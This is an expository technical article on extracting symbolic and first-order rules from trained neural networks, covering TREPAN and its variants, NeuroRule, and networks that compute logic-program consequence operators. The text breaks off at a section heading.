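# Extracting First-Order Logic Rules from Neural Networks: TREPAN, Relational Data and Neural-Symbolic Systems

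## First-order rules, trained networks and what counts as extraction

A neural network consists of simple numerical units joined by weighted links. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. What the network has learned is then in the weights, which a person sees only as a long list of numbers. Rule extraction means trying to restate what the network has learned as logic. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini et al., 2024) defines it as any algorithm that takes a trained predictor and produces symbolic knowledge reflecting the predictor's behaviour "with high fidelity".

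Rule extraction from neural networks is older than the current interest in explaining AI systems. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988. *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1994) says people wanted such rules to see what a network had learned, to make a scientific finding explicit, to explain later decisions, or to pass the result to another program such as a planner.

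Most extracted rules are propositional. They test a fixed list of true-or-false attributes, as in "if the patient has a fever and no rash, then class 1". First-order rules describe objects and the relations between them, and have proved much harder to extract from a network.

### Rules with variables

Take a family. The expression `mother(ann, carol)` states that Ann is Carol's mother. Here `mother` is a predicate, the name of a relation, while `ann` and `carol` are constants, each standing for one particular person. A variable, written with a capital letter, stands for anyone at all. A predicate applied to constants or variables is a literal, and so is the negation of one. A clause joins literals into a rule:

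`mother_in_law(A, B) ← mother(A, C), wife(C, B)`

In words, A is the mother-in-law of B if A is the mother of some C and C is the wife of B. The literal before the arrow is the head, or conclusion. The literals after it form the body, and all of them must hold. A clause with one head and no negation in its body is a Horn rule.

Datalog is the language of such rules without function symbols. A function symbol builds new terms from old ones, such as `mother_of(ann)` and then `mother_of(mother_of(ann))`, so even a single person gives infinitely many terms. Without function symbols, a finite list of people gives a finite list of possible facts, which matters a good deal when the rules have to fit inside a network of fixed size.

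The difficult part of the mother-in-law rule is C, who appears in the body but not in the head. An ordinary learner might work from a table in which each row is a pair (A, B) and the columns record A's age, B's sex and whether the two share an address. No column mentions a third person. One remedy is to add two columns for every member of the family, such as "A is the mother of Carol" and "Carol is the wife of B". For 20 people that makes 40 extra columns, and the single clause becomes 20 propositional rules, one for each possible C. When a 21st person marries in, the table has no column for her. Adding the single column "A is the mother of B's wife" would solve this, but whoever added it would already have worked out the body of the rule. Propositionalisation, which turns relational data into a table, generates columns like this one automatically.

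Symbolic learners can handle variables directly. In inductive logic programming (ILP), the learner receives positive examples (Ann is Bob's mother-in-law), negative examples, and background knowledge, here a list of who is whose mother and wife. It searches for clauses that, together with the background knowledge, derive all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) divides the methods by direction of search. Bottom-up methods start from specific clauses built from the examples and generalise them. Top-down methods start from the most general clause, under which everyone is everyone's mother-in-law, and add conditions. Both kinds of method look for rules that fit the data, whereas a rule extracted from a network is good if it matches the network's behaviour, including its mistakes.

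### Fidelity is not soundness

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rules give the true answer, and fidelity is the share in which they give the network's answer. A network trained only on the in-laws of married men might output "yes" for a wife's mother and never for a husband's mother. The clause above has perfect fidelity to this network but is wrong about every married woman's mother-in-law. Extraction should still produce this clause, because a rule that corrected the network's error would hide it.

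Two stricter terms concern all possible inputs and not just a test sample. A rule is sound if, on every possible dataset, it derives only facts the network also predicts. A rule set is complete if it derives every fact the network predicts. To see how far soundness can part from fidelity, suppose an extractor drops the condition that A is a woman and returns this clause for the same network:

`mother_in_law(A, B) ← parent(A, C), wife(C, B)`

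We can test it on three invented sets of family records. Each has 1,000 pairs of people, and the network outputs "yes" for 50 of those pairs.

| Fathers of wives in the records | Network: yes | Rule: yes | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Four | 50 | 54 | 99.6% |
| All 50 | 50 | 100 | 95% |

The rule is unsound throughout, even in the first row, where no test could have revealed it. In the last row half of what it derives is false by the network's own lights, and fidelity still stands at 95%, because most pairs of people are not in-laws and both sides output "no" for them. An empty rule set, which derives nothing, would also score 95% on these records, and it is perfectly sound. Relational data is usually lopsided in this way, so a fidelity figure on its own says little about whether anyone can trust the individual rules. The unsound rule, incidentally, is complete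 for this network. (The word needs watching: El Mekkaoui and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of input examples that the rules cover.)

Comprehensibility is the least precise of the measures. Shavlik called how to measure it a major question in 1994, and researchers still usually count the rules and the conditions in each. Counting is crude because a short condition can stand for many longer ones. For example, "at least 5 of these 10 hold", which is an m-of-n test, takes one line but abbreviates 252 separate conjunctions.

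### Outside the network, inside it, or both

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) introduced the standard classification in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*. They sorted methods along five dimensions: the expressive power of the rules, the quality of the rules, the amount of computation required, how well the method applies to other networks, and translucency, their term for how much the method uses the network's internal structure. Later surveys mostly kept translucency.

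Pedagogical extraction uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The extractor uses the trained network as an oracle to label any cases it needs, then fits rules to the labels. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, builds a decision tree this way. The approach works on any kind of predictor, and Ciatto and colleagues classified nearly half of the methods they surveyed as pedagogical.

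Decompositional extraction derives rules from a network's weights or individual units. The extractor searches for combinations of inputs that switch a given unit on, writes each combination as a rule, and chains the rules from layer to layer to connect the network's inputs to its outputs. A unit with n true-or-false inputs has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so 20 inputs give more than a million. The method also relies on each hidden unit behaving like a true-or-false statement and standing for something. El Mekkaoui and colleagues doubt that this holds, because networks tend to spread one concept over many units and to use one unit for many concepts.

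Eclectic methods examine the inside of the network but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs. Their review classes validity interval analysis as eclectic. This method, which Thrun introduced in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, converts a candidate rule's conditions into ranges of activation and uses linear programming to check whether those ranges can propagate consistently through the network.

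*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extracting rules from a network after training always leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap", because the rule and the network are separate things. It proposes instead a network whose weights are themselves a formula, under certain conditions on its units. The objection to extraction is too broad, because a threshold unit with true-or-false inputs can be described exactly by listing every combination of inputs that switches it on. A gap appears when the extractor stops listing combinations early or rounds continuous activations to true or false, and it generally has to do one or the other on all but small networks.

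### Insert, train, extract

Extraction can also be the last step of a longer process. Shavlik describes a three-step cycle: put approximate symbolic knowledge into a network, refine the network on examples, and extract the revised knowledge. The aim is to extract better rules than the ones put in.

KBANN (short for knowledge-based artificial neural network) is the best-known early system of this kind. Shavlik's example starts from three rules: a if b and c; b if d, e and f; c if f and g. KBANN creates a unit for each letter and strong links wherever a rule connects two letters. It sets the weights so that a unit becomes highly active only when its rule applies. For b, three weights of 4 and a threshold of 10 would work, since three true inputs add up to 12 and two only to 8. KBANN also adds links with zero weight, including links from an input h that appears in no rule, so that training can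 introduce new conditions. If training then lowered the threshold of b to 7, any two of its three inputs would suffice, and the extracted rule would be "b if at least two of d, e and f". The extractor that Towell and Shavlik published in 1993 produces about one such m-of-n test for each unit.

KBANN refined rules for finding genes, for protein folding and for controlling a simple chemical plant. Its networks learned faster than ordinary ones and did better on new examples. In experiments by Geoffrey Towell, even the rules extracted after training outperformed those from purely symbolic systems for revising rules, which is the strongest argument for using a network to revise rules. But KBANN performed poorly when the initial rule set was too incomplete, and the 1993 extractor worked well only where the weights fell into a few clusters, as they tend to do in a network built from rules.

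The letters in the example stand for whole statements, and none contains a variable. Shavlik noted that methods for inserting first-order theories into networks were lacking because such theories require symbolic structures of unbounded size, while a network's size is usually fixed once training ends.

### The propositional fixation

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had already made this complaint more generally. Smolensky's *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) proposed that neural networks model a level of thought beneath symbols. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), the draft of a published reply, McCarthy answered that the networks he had seen suffered from the "unary or even propositional fixation of 1950s pattern recognition". Their inputs were all properties of a single fixed object.

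McCarthy's example was a network that classified rooms by their contents, such as a stove. A butler's pantry is defined by its place between the kitchen and the dining room, which no property of a single room can express. McCarthy thought that teaching the network to recognise one might mean building an entirely different network and reusing nothing from the old one. He asked what the inputs and outputs would be for a network that could identify every room in a house, including those defined by their neighbours.

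McCarthy was writing about what networks can represent and set aside how they learn, but his point also applies to extraction. If a network's inputs describe one room at a time, no extractor will recover the relation "between" from its weights.

In *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2004), Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler listed open problems, the second of which was how to extract first-order rules from a network. To the best of their knowledge, every existing technique produced only propositional rules. They had a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, a network can approximate a logic program's consequence operator, the function that takes a set of facts and returns what the program derives from it in one step. The result guarantees that a suitable network exists but doesn't show how to build one, and they found it "by no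 means obvious" how the known extraction techniques could recover first-order rules from such a network.

Several other problems on their list explain why. Networks that represented terms as fixed-length vectors could not reliably store and recall terms nested more than five deep. Networks that gave terms dedicated units needed a number of links that grew with the cube of the term's size, and nobody knew how to train them. It is also impossible to fix in advance how many times a derivation will use a rule. For example, with the rule "A is an ancestor of B if A is a parent of some C and C is an ancestor of B", tracing descent through forty generations takes more copies of the rule than tracing it through four.

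A decade later, d'Avila Garcez, Besold and colleagues (2015) reported in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* that networks could now represent fragments of first-order logic, and counted this as an answer to McCarthy. They also conceded that the main systems had worked only on small examples or as proofs of concept, that attempts to achieve useful performance had so far failed, and that extraction from large networks remained a challenge.

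### How many methods output relational rules

Very few extraction methods produce first-order rules, according to the two systematic reviews. Ciatto and colleagues classified 132 methods by the kind of statement each produces. Three, all from 2021, output subject-relation-object triplets, which are relational but state facts about named things and contain no variables. The reviewers marked a fourth method as able to output "any" form. They list none as producing first-order rules, and they conclude that all the formalisms in use are essentially special cases of propositional logic. El Mekkaoui and colleagues covered 81 methods for feedforward networks, most designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. Their account of the 1995 classification mentions first-order rules as a possible form for extracted rules, but their own table of rule forms has entries for propositional, m-of-n,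 oblique (inequalities over weighted sums of inputs) and fuzzy rules, and none for first-order rules.

The count of zero depends partly on where the reviewers looked and what they counted as extraction. Ciatto and colleagues read the first two pages of results for each search query and followed up the references of earlier surveys, and they acknowledge that they may have missed work published under other names. Their definition of extraction requires a predictor that has already finished training, and they classify several systems that learn first-order rules by gradient descent as knowledge injection. One is Evans and Grefenstette's 2018 differentiable ILP system. According to the 2019 survey by d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, it generates candidate clauses from templates and attaches a trainable weight to each. Reading off the clauses with the highest weights does produce first-order rules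 from a trained network, but the network's designers put those clauses there before training began.

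## TREPAN: building a decision tree by querying the network

Craven and Shavlik treated extraction as an ordinary learning problem, except that the learner can query its oracle, the trained network, on as many new inputs as it needs.

A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of tests. Each internal node holds a test, such as "is the patient over 60?", and the answer determines which branch the input takes. A leaf, where a branch ends, holds a class. Every path from the top of the tree (the root) to a leaf is therefore a propositional rule. Standard learners such as C4.5 run short of examples as the tree grows. If 400 examples start at the root, five even splits leave only about 12 at each node for choosing the next test. TREPAN tops up each node with artificial inputs before choosing a test there. In the 1995 experiments, it always considered at least 1,000 inputs per node.

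### Drawing inputs for a node

The algorithm first runs every training example through the network and replaces the original label with the network's answer.

Invented inputs should look like real ones, so TREPAN models the training data one feature at a time. For a feature with a few possible values, it counts how often each value occurs. For a continuous feature, it places a small bell curve over each observed value and adds up the curves, a method called kernel density estimation. This gives each feature's marginal distribution, which is how the feature varies when we ignore the others. TREPAN makes a new input by drawing a random value from each distribution.

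An invented input is useful at a node only if it passes the tests on the path from the root. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives an example in which x₁ lies between 0 and 1, x₂ is true or false, and all values are equally likely. To reach the node, an input must have x₁ above 0.4 and meet at least one of two conditions: x₁ is below 0.6, or x₂ is true. Given that x₁ is above 0.4, it is below 0.6 with probability 1/3, while x₂ is true with probability 1/2. TREPAN picks one of the two conditions to enforce, with probabilities proportional to these (2/5 and 3/5). If it picks "x₂ is true", it sets x₂ to true and draws x₁ from between 0.4 and 1.

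The procedure is quick but not exact. In this example, 40% of the inputs it produces meet both conditions, compared with 25% of those that would remain if we drew inputs at random and discarded the ones that failed the tests.

Drawing each feature separately is a bigger weakness. If half the patients in the training data are men and 4% of all patients are pregnant, about 2% of the invented patients will be pregnant men. The network will classify them like any other input, and TREPAN will use those classifications in building the tree.

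### Choosing which node to expand

Most tree learners finish one branch before they start on the next. TREPAN instead expands whichever node offers the most fidelity to gain. It scores each node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already gives the network's answer. A node with reach 0.4 and fidelity 0.9 scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A node with reach 0.1 and fidelity 0.5 scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first, even though four times as many inputs arrive at the other one.

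The score is the share of all inputs that reach the node and get the wrong answer there, so it is also the most that further splitting at that node could add to the fidelity of the whole tree. In the example, that is 4 percentage points compared with 5.

### From a single condition to an m-of-n test

At the chosen node, TREPAN first looks for the best single condition. It ranks the candidates by gain ratio, which is based on information gain, the amount by which a split reduces uncertainty about the class. Suppose the network outputs "yes" for 50 of the 100 inputs at a node, which is one bit of uncertainty. A condition splits them into a group with 40 yes and 10 no and a group with 10 yes and 40 no. Each group has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the information gain is 0.28 bits. The gain ratio divides this by the uncertainty about which group an input falls into, which is one bit for two equal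 groups. This division keeps TREPAN from favouring tests with many outcomes.

The winning condition is the seed of an m-of-n test. The search comes from ID2-of-3, a tree learner that Murphy and Pazzani published in 1991. It is a hill-climbing search: it tries small changes to the current test, moves to a better one whenever it finds one, and stops when no change raises the gain ratio. It can change a test in two ways:

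- add a condition and leave m alone, so that 2-of-{a, b} becomes 2-of-{a, b, c}
- add a condition and raise m by one, so that 2-of-{a, b, c} becomes 3-of-{a, b, c, d}

Adding a condition alone makes a test easier to pass, while raising m as well makes it harder. Starting from the seed a, the search might move to 2-of-{a, not b}, which simply means "a and not b", and from there to 2-of-{a, not b, c}. Written out in ordinary logic, this last test is

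(a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (¬b ∧ c)

or "a and not b, or a and c, or not b and c". A tree that tests one feature at a time needs five internal nodes to express it.

Hill-climbing can go wrong at the first step. Suppose the network's behaviour is 2-of-{not a, not b, not c}. The conditions "a" and "not a" split the inputs identically, so they tie as seeds, and a search that starts from "a" will miss the right test. Craven fixed this in his later version by keeping the two best candidates at each step. He also switched to plain information gain, because all of TREPAN's tests have two outcomes, and added a statistical check that rejects changes that barely alter the split.

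TREPAN never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path. Without this restriction, finding an input that passes every test on the path could become a hard search problem.

### When to stop

A node becomes a leaf when almost all the inputs that reach it belong to one class. Let p be the proportion of inputs at the node that fall into its most common class. TREPAN queries the network until there is enough evidence to conclude that p is at least 1 − ε, allowing a probability δ of being wrong. Craven and Shavlik set both parameters to 0.05. Under the formula in Craven's thesis, the number of inputs required is z²(1 − ε)/ε, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. With both parameters at 0.05, z is 1.645 and TREPAN needs 52 inputs. The network must assign all 52 to the same class. If it assigns even one to a different class, the node can still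 be split.

The user also limits the number of internal nodes. Describing some networks faithfully would take an enormous tree, and the limit lets the user trade fidelity for a tree small enough to read.

### The 1995 experiments

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems. The heart data (303 patients, 13 features) records who has heart disease. The promoter data (468 DNA sequences, 57 features) marks where the reading of a gene begins. The protein-coding data (20,000 DNA sequences, 64 features) separates stretches that encode proteins from those that don't. The voting data (435 members of Congress, 15 features) gives each member's party and votes, except for one vote that the researchers removed to make the problem harder.

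The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation for three of the problems and four-fold for protein coding. They limited TREPAN's trees to 15 internal nodes and compared TREPAN with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which learned trees directly from the data.

| Measure | Heart | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
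| Accuracy of TREPAN's trees | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy of C4.5's trees | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy of ID2-of-3's trees | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Fidelity of TREPAN's trees | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |

On every problem, TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the trees that C4.5 and ID2-of-3 learned from the data. Their lead over those trees was statistically significant on every problem except promoters. For these problems, then, training a network and extracting a tree from it produced a more accurate readable classifier than learning a tree directly from the data. However, the choice of problems favoured this approach. Craven says in his thesis that he selected problems on which networks beat tree learners, because otherwise there is little point in extracting anything.

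TREPAN's trees also had fewer internal nodes than the others on all four problems. The largest difference was on protein coding, where they averaged 10 nodes against 66 for ID2-of-3 and 155 for C4.5. Part of this gap arose because TREPAN had to stop at 15 nodes, while C4.5 had no limit. A node with an m-of-n test also takes longer to read than a node with a single condition. If we count conditions instead of nodes, TREPAN's trees are still much smaller on protein coding (36 against 155 for C4.5), but C4.5's trees are smaller on promoters (11.2 against 23.8) and slightly smaller on the other two problems.

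A protein-coding tree in Craven's thesis has only two tests, an 11-of-13 and a 14-of-28, but it is still hard to interpret. Each condition is the presence or absence of one codon, a three-letter sequence of DNA. The 14-of-28 test abbreviates about 40 million conjunctions. Three of the conditions in the 11-of-13 test are the absence of taa, tag and tga, which makes biological sense because these codons end a protein. But the test allows any two conditions to fail, so a sequence that contains two of these stop codons can still pass. A biologist could quickly check the list of codons and still not know how the tree will classify a given sequence.

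### How accuracy and fidelity come apart

On the promoter data, the trees matched the true labels (87.6%) more often than they matched the network (85.7%). Because there are only two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever the tree and network disagree. They disagreed on 14.3% of the test examples, and the network was 3 percentage points more accurate overall, so only the network was right on 8.65% of the examples and only the tree was right on 5.65%.

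Those 5.65% are a bonus for someone who just wants a good classifier, but they are errors in an account of the network.

Fidelity also limits how much the tree's accuracy can differ from the network's. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. Readers can use this limit to check published figures.

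### Removing parts of the algorithm

Craven later reran TREPAN with individual parts removed. He added two problems to the original four: predicting stress in English words and diagnosing faults in telephone lines.

On most problems, m-of-n tests gave higher fidelity for the same number of nodes. On the promoters problem, a tree with one m-of-n test matched the network better than much larger trees with ordinary tests. Best-first expansion made no visible difference to fidelity compared with growing the tree one level at a time, but it lets the user stop at any number of nodes.

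The benefit of invented inputs depended on the dataset and on how the inputs were drawn. When Craven used only the training examples, fidelity clearly fell on heart disease, promoters and word stress. It hardly changed on voting or on protein coding, which already had plenty of examples. On the telephone data it rose from 89.3% to over 95%. The features in that dataset depend heavily on one another, and Craven's explanation is that drawing them separately produced misleading inputs, much like the pregnant men above. Drawing all values with equal probability, instead of following the marginal distributions, was worse still, with clear losses on heart disease, word stress and especially the telephone data.

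Craven also applied TREPAN to networks that other people had trained without planning to extract rules from them. One controlled the lifts in a simulated ten-storey building by estimating the long-run value of stopping at a floor and of carrying on. A tree with four internal nodes chose the same action as the network in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Most disagreements occurred when the network's estimates for the two actions were almost equal, so the choice hardly mattered. The fidelity percentage counts these the same as serious disagreements.

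### Trepan Reloaded: preferring general concepts

A faithful tree may still be hard to use if its tests involve obscure features. In *TREPAN Reloaded*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2020) steered the algorithm towards more familiar features using an ontology, a formal description of a domain's concepts and how they relate. They assumed that people find general concepts easier to understand than specific ones.

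The method measures how specific a concept is by its information content:

IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts that fall under X) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

When TREPAN Reloaded chooses a split, it multiplies each feature's information gain by 1 − IC, where IC is the feature's information content in an ontology. More general concepts have lower IC. In the paper's example ontology of 13 concepts, 12 fall under "entity", which gives it an IC of about 0.03. Only two fall under "loan applicant" (the concept itself and the empty concept), which gives it an IC of 0.73. A specific feature with a gain of 0.30 and an IC of 0.73 scores 0.08, while a general feature with a gain of only 0.10 and an IC of 0.03 scores about 0.10 and is chosen instead. A feature that doesn't appear in the ontology scores zero, so the tree can never use it, even if the network relies on it heavily.

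The researchers trained one network on loan applications and another on heart disease. They extracted small, medium and large trees from each network, with and without the ontology. They then tested the trees on 63 volunteers, each of whom saw the six trees for one domain. The volunteers used a tree to classify a case in one task, and in another they judged whether a statement about a tree was true, for example that education affects eligibility for a loan.

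| Task and measure | TREPAN | TREPAN Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a case: correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| Classifying a case: average time | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judging a statement: correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| Judging a statement: average time | 36 s | 27 s |

Volunteers were also more confident with the ontology-based trees and rated them easier to understand. This is better evidence of comprehensibility than the usual count of nodes. Still, the volunteers were friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and the comparison used six pairs of trees, so it is hard to tell how well the result would generalize to other trees.

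Fidelity fell only slightly, from 92.7% to 92.6% on loans and from 89.2% to 88.2% on heart disease. However, the heart disease figures fail the check above. Confalonieri and colleagues report 94.65% accuracy for the network and 82.43% for the ordinary TREPAN trees, a gap of 12.2 points. A fidelity of 89.2% allows a gap of at most 10.8 points, so the figures cannot all describe the same set of patients.

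### TREPAC: a guarantee on fidelity

A fidelity score from a test set is only an estimate. A guarantee would be better, and the usual kind in learning theory is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). A PAC guarantee for extraction would state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the tree disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Craven considered this for TREPAN in 1996 but noted that PAC guarantees hold only if the inputs come from the true distribution, and TREPAN draws them from an estimate of it.

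Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, obtained a guarantee by simplifying the algorithm. Their version, TREPAC, draws a single sample at the start, has the network label it, and grows the whole tree from it. TREPAC draws no further inputs at the nodes, because inputs chosen to fit a path would no longer follow the distribution the guarantee applies to. The researchers left that problem for future work.

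How large must the sample be? Call a tree bad if it disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of inputs. A bad tree is unlikely to make k or fewer mistakes on a large sample. Multiplying that small probability by the number of possible trees, |H|, gives an upper limit on the chance that any bad tree slips through, and the sample has to be large enough to push this limit below δ. Ozaki and colleagues arrive at the following size, provided that m is also at least k/ε:

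m ≥ (1/ε) × [ln(|H| (k + 1) ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k

The formula is slightly wrong. With k = 0 it reduces to (1/ε) × ln(|H|ε/δ), whereas the standard result has no ε inside the logarithm. If there are only two possible trees, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, the formula requires a sample of zero inputs, which can't guarantee anything. The error comes from a step in the proof that assumes ε ≥ εⁱ for every i from 0 to k, which is false when i = 0.

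The mistake does little harm in their experiment, which tested four versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa for gender bias. Each model had to fill in the first word of sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the researchers recorded whether it preferred "he" or "she". With ε at 0.2 and δ at 0.1, the formula gave samples of 124 to 546 sentences, depending on the size of the tree and the number of errors allowed. For the smallest sample, using the researchers' own count of 3²² possible trees, a direct calculation shows that the chance of a bad tree being accepted is at most about 3%, well under the 10% allowed.

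The trees mostly tested occupations. Half of the common rules Ozaki and colleagues tallied were "nurse, therefore she". The next most common rules assigned "he" to industrialists, footballers and boxers. Trees with 18 internal nodes reproduced every label in their samples, while smaller trees made a few mistakes.

Five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations make only 360 possible sentences, fewer than the largest samples. The researchers could have tested each model on all 360 and measured fidelity exactly. The guarantee is useful when there are too many inputs to list, but even then it applies only to the tree as a whole. With ε at 0.2, a rule that applies to 10% of inputs could be wrong on all of them without breaking the guarantee, so PAC fidelity is much weaker than soundness.

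### NeuroRule: evolving rules against a network

Extraction by query can also produce a list of if-then rules instead of a tree. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) does this with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm starts with a population of 100 rule sets and scores each by how often its answer matches the network's. It then combines and mutates the better ones for 200 generations. When several rules apply to an input, the rule set adds up their weights for each class and picks the class with the highest total. If no rule applies, a default rule supplies the answer.

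The researchers trained small networks on three medical datasets, for breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. To see how well the rules worked for unusual patients, they trained only on patients whose measurements fell in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the range and kept the extreme cases for a separate test.

Rule sets evolved for agreement alone were too long to read, often with more than 100 conditions. Also rewarding brevity made them much shorter, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the diabetes data with the 80% split, the average fell from 103 conditions to 6, while accuracy on ordinary patients rose from 72.0% to 72.4%.

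The rules evolved for agreement alone were more accurate than the network on the extreme cases in seven of the nine comparisons. Kodavanti and colleagues take this as a sign that the rules capture general principles, but it is a defect in rules meant to explain the network. In one heart disease comparison, the rules were right on 85.7% of the extreme cases and the network on 71.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 13.8% of those patients. A doctor who relied on the rules to learn how the network handles unusual patients would overestimate its accuracy. The published tables report accuracy but not fidelity, so we can't tell how much larger the true disagreement was.

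NeuroRule can also work without the original training data, which helps when hospitals or companies can't share their records. In this mode it draws each feature's value at random between the feature's minimum and maximum and has the network label the results. Accuracy on ordinary patients fell by between 0.7 and 7.5 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to random inputs often landing where the network had little training data and performs poorly, which the rules then reproduce. If so, some of the accuracy may have been lost because the rules match the network faithfully on inputs that few real patients would produce. Craven had a similar problem thirty years earlier when he drew inputs with equal probability.

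### Why the rules stay propositional

TREPAN can describe almost any classifier, but Craven notes that the input must be a list of feature values. Every query is so one row of a table whose columns were fixed before training, and the extracted rules can test only those columns. NeuroRule is slightly more flexible because its conditions can compare two features, as in "the first blood pressure reading is higher than the second". Both readings still belong to the same row, so the rule cannot refer to another patient.

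TREPAN Reloaded uses an ontology that contains relations, but it doesn't put those relations into the tree. The loan ontology in Confalonieri and colleagues states that every loan applicant is a person who has applied for some loan, which connects two objects. TREPAN Reloaded only counts how many concepts fall under "loan applicant" and turns the count into the number 0.73. That number affects which column the tree tests, but it doesn't add a column or a variable for the relation "has applied for". To get relations out of TREPAN, someone has to put them into the columns before the network is trained and translate the columns back into clauses afterwards.

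## The core method: networks that compute a first-order inference step

In 1994, Hölldobler and Kalinke started with a logic program and built a network that computes what follows from it, the reverse of extracting rules from a network. Such networks are a good test case for extraction because we know in advance which rules an extractor should find.

The network computes the program's consequence operator, T_P. For a set of facts I, T_P(I) contains the head of every clause whose body is true in I, and any fact missing from I counts as false. The output becomes the next input until it stops changing. The final set is a fixed point of T_P, meaning that T_P(I) = I and the program derives exactly the facts already in the set. This approach is called the core method.

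### One unit per fact

Take a program with two rules:

`rain ←`

`wet ← rain, ¬covered`

The first rule has an empty body, so it always applies. Under the second, the ground is wet if it is raining and the ground isn't covered. *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks* (Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, 2005) describes the standard construction. The network has an input unit and an output unit for each possible fact (rain, wet and covered) and a hidden unit for each rule.

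Each unnegated fact in a clause's body is linked to the clause's hidden unit with weight 1, and each negated fact with weight −1. The hidden unit switches on when its total input exceeds a threshold, which is the number of unnegated facts in the body minus one half. For the second clause the threshold is 0.5, and the input exceeds it only when rain is on and covered is off. The first clause has no inputs and a threshold of −0.5, so its unit is always on. Each hidden unit that is on then switches on the output unit for its clause's head.

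Start with every input off. The first pass gives {rain}, the second gives {rain, wet}, and the third changes nothing.

Some programs never settle. For example, Hitzler (2007) uses one in *Neural-Symbolic Integration* that includes the clauses d ← e and e ← d. If d starts on and e starts off, they swap values on every pass. D'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) note in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* that programs without such cycles always reach a fixed point. In 1999, d'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha replaced the thresholds with smooth functions so that backpropagation could train the network, and called the system CILP.

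### An infinite set of facts in one number

Now take a first-order program with a function symbol, where s(X) means the number after X:

`even(0) ←`

`even(s(X)) ← ¬even(X)`

This program has infinitely many possible facts: even(0), even(1), even(2) and so on. A network with one unit per fact would have to be infinite, as Bader and Hitzler (2005) point out in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*. Seda and Lane dealt with this by keeping only a finite number of the program's variable-free clauses. Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr (1999) instead encoded the whole set of facts as a single real number.

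They first number the facts with a level mapping, which gives each one its own positive whole number. Here even(0) has level 1, even(1) has level 2, and so on. The code of a set I is then

R(I) = the sum of b^(−level(A)) over all facts A in I

With b = 4, the set {even(0), even(2)} has the code 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64. In base 4 this is 0.101, where each digit shows whether the corresponding fact is in the set. The base must be at least 3 because in base 2, 0.1000… and 0.0111… are the same number. The set containing only even(0) would then have the same code as the set of all the other facts.

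T_P now becomes a function on numbers: decode x into a set of facts, apply T_P, and encode the result. For the program above, the output always contains even(0), which contributes 1/4. If the input set is empty, the output also contains every other fact, and these contribute 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/12. Each fact in the input removes the next fact from the output. The next fact is worth a quarter as much, so the facts in the input remove x/4 in total. This gives

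f(x) = 1/4 + 1/12 − x/4 = 1/3 − x/4

A single linear unit with a weight of −1/4 and a bias of 1/3 computes this function exactly. If we start from the empty set and feed the output back in, we get:

| Pass | x | Numbers that count as even |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | none |
| 1 | 1/3 | all |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 13/48 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, … |
| 4 | 17/64 | 0, 2 |

After n passes the first n facts are correct, and each pass cuts the distance to the fixed point to a quarter. Solving x = 1/3 − x/4 gives the fixed point x = 4/15. This equals 1/4 + 1/64 + 1/1024 + …, or 0.10101… in base 4. A single unit with two parameters therefore converges to a number that encodes an infinite set of facts, "0, 2, 4, … are even".

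The same holds for other programs whenever T_P is contractive, meaning it always brings two different inputs closer together by at least some fixed factor. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues explain that repeatedly applying even an approximate version of T_P then leads to a state that corresponds to a model of the program.

### Which programs have a network

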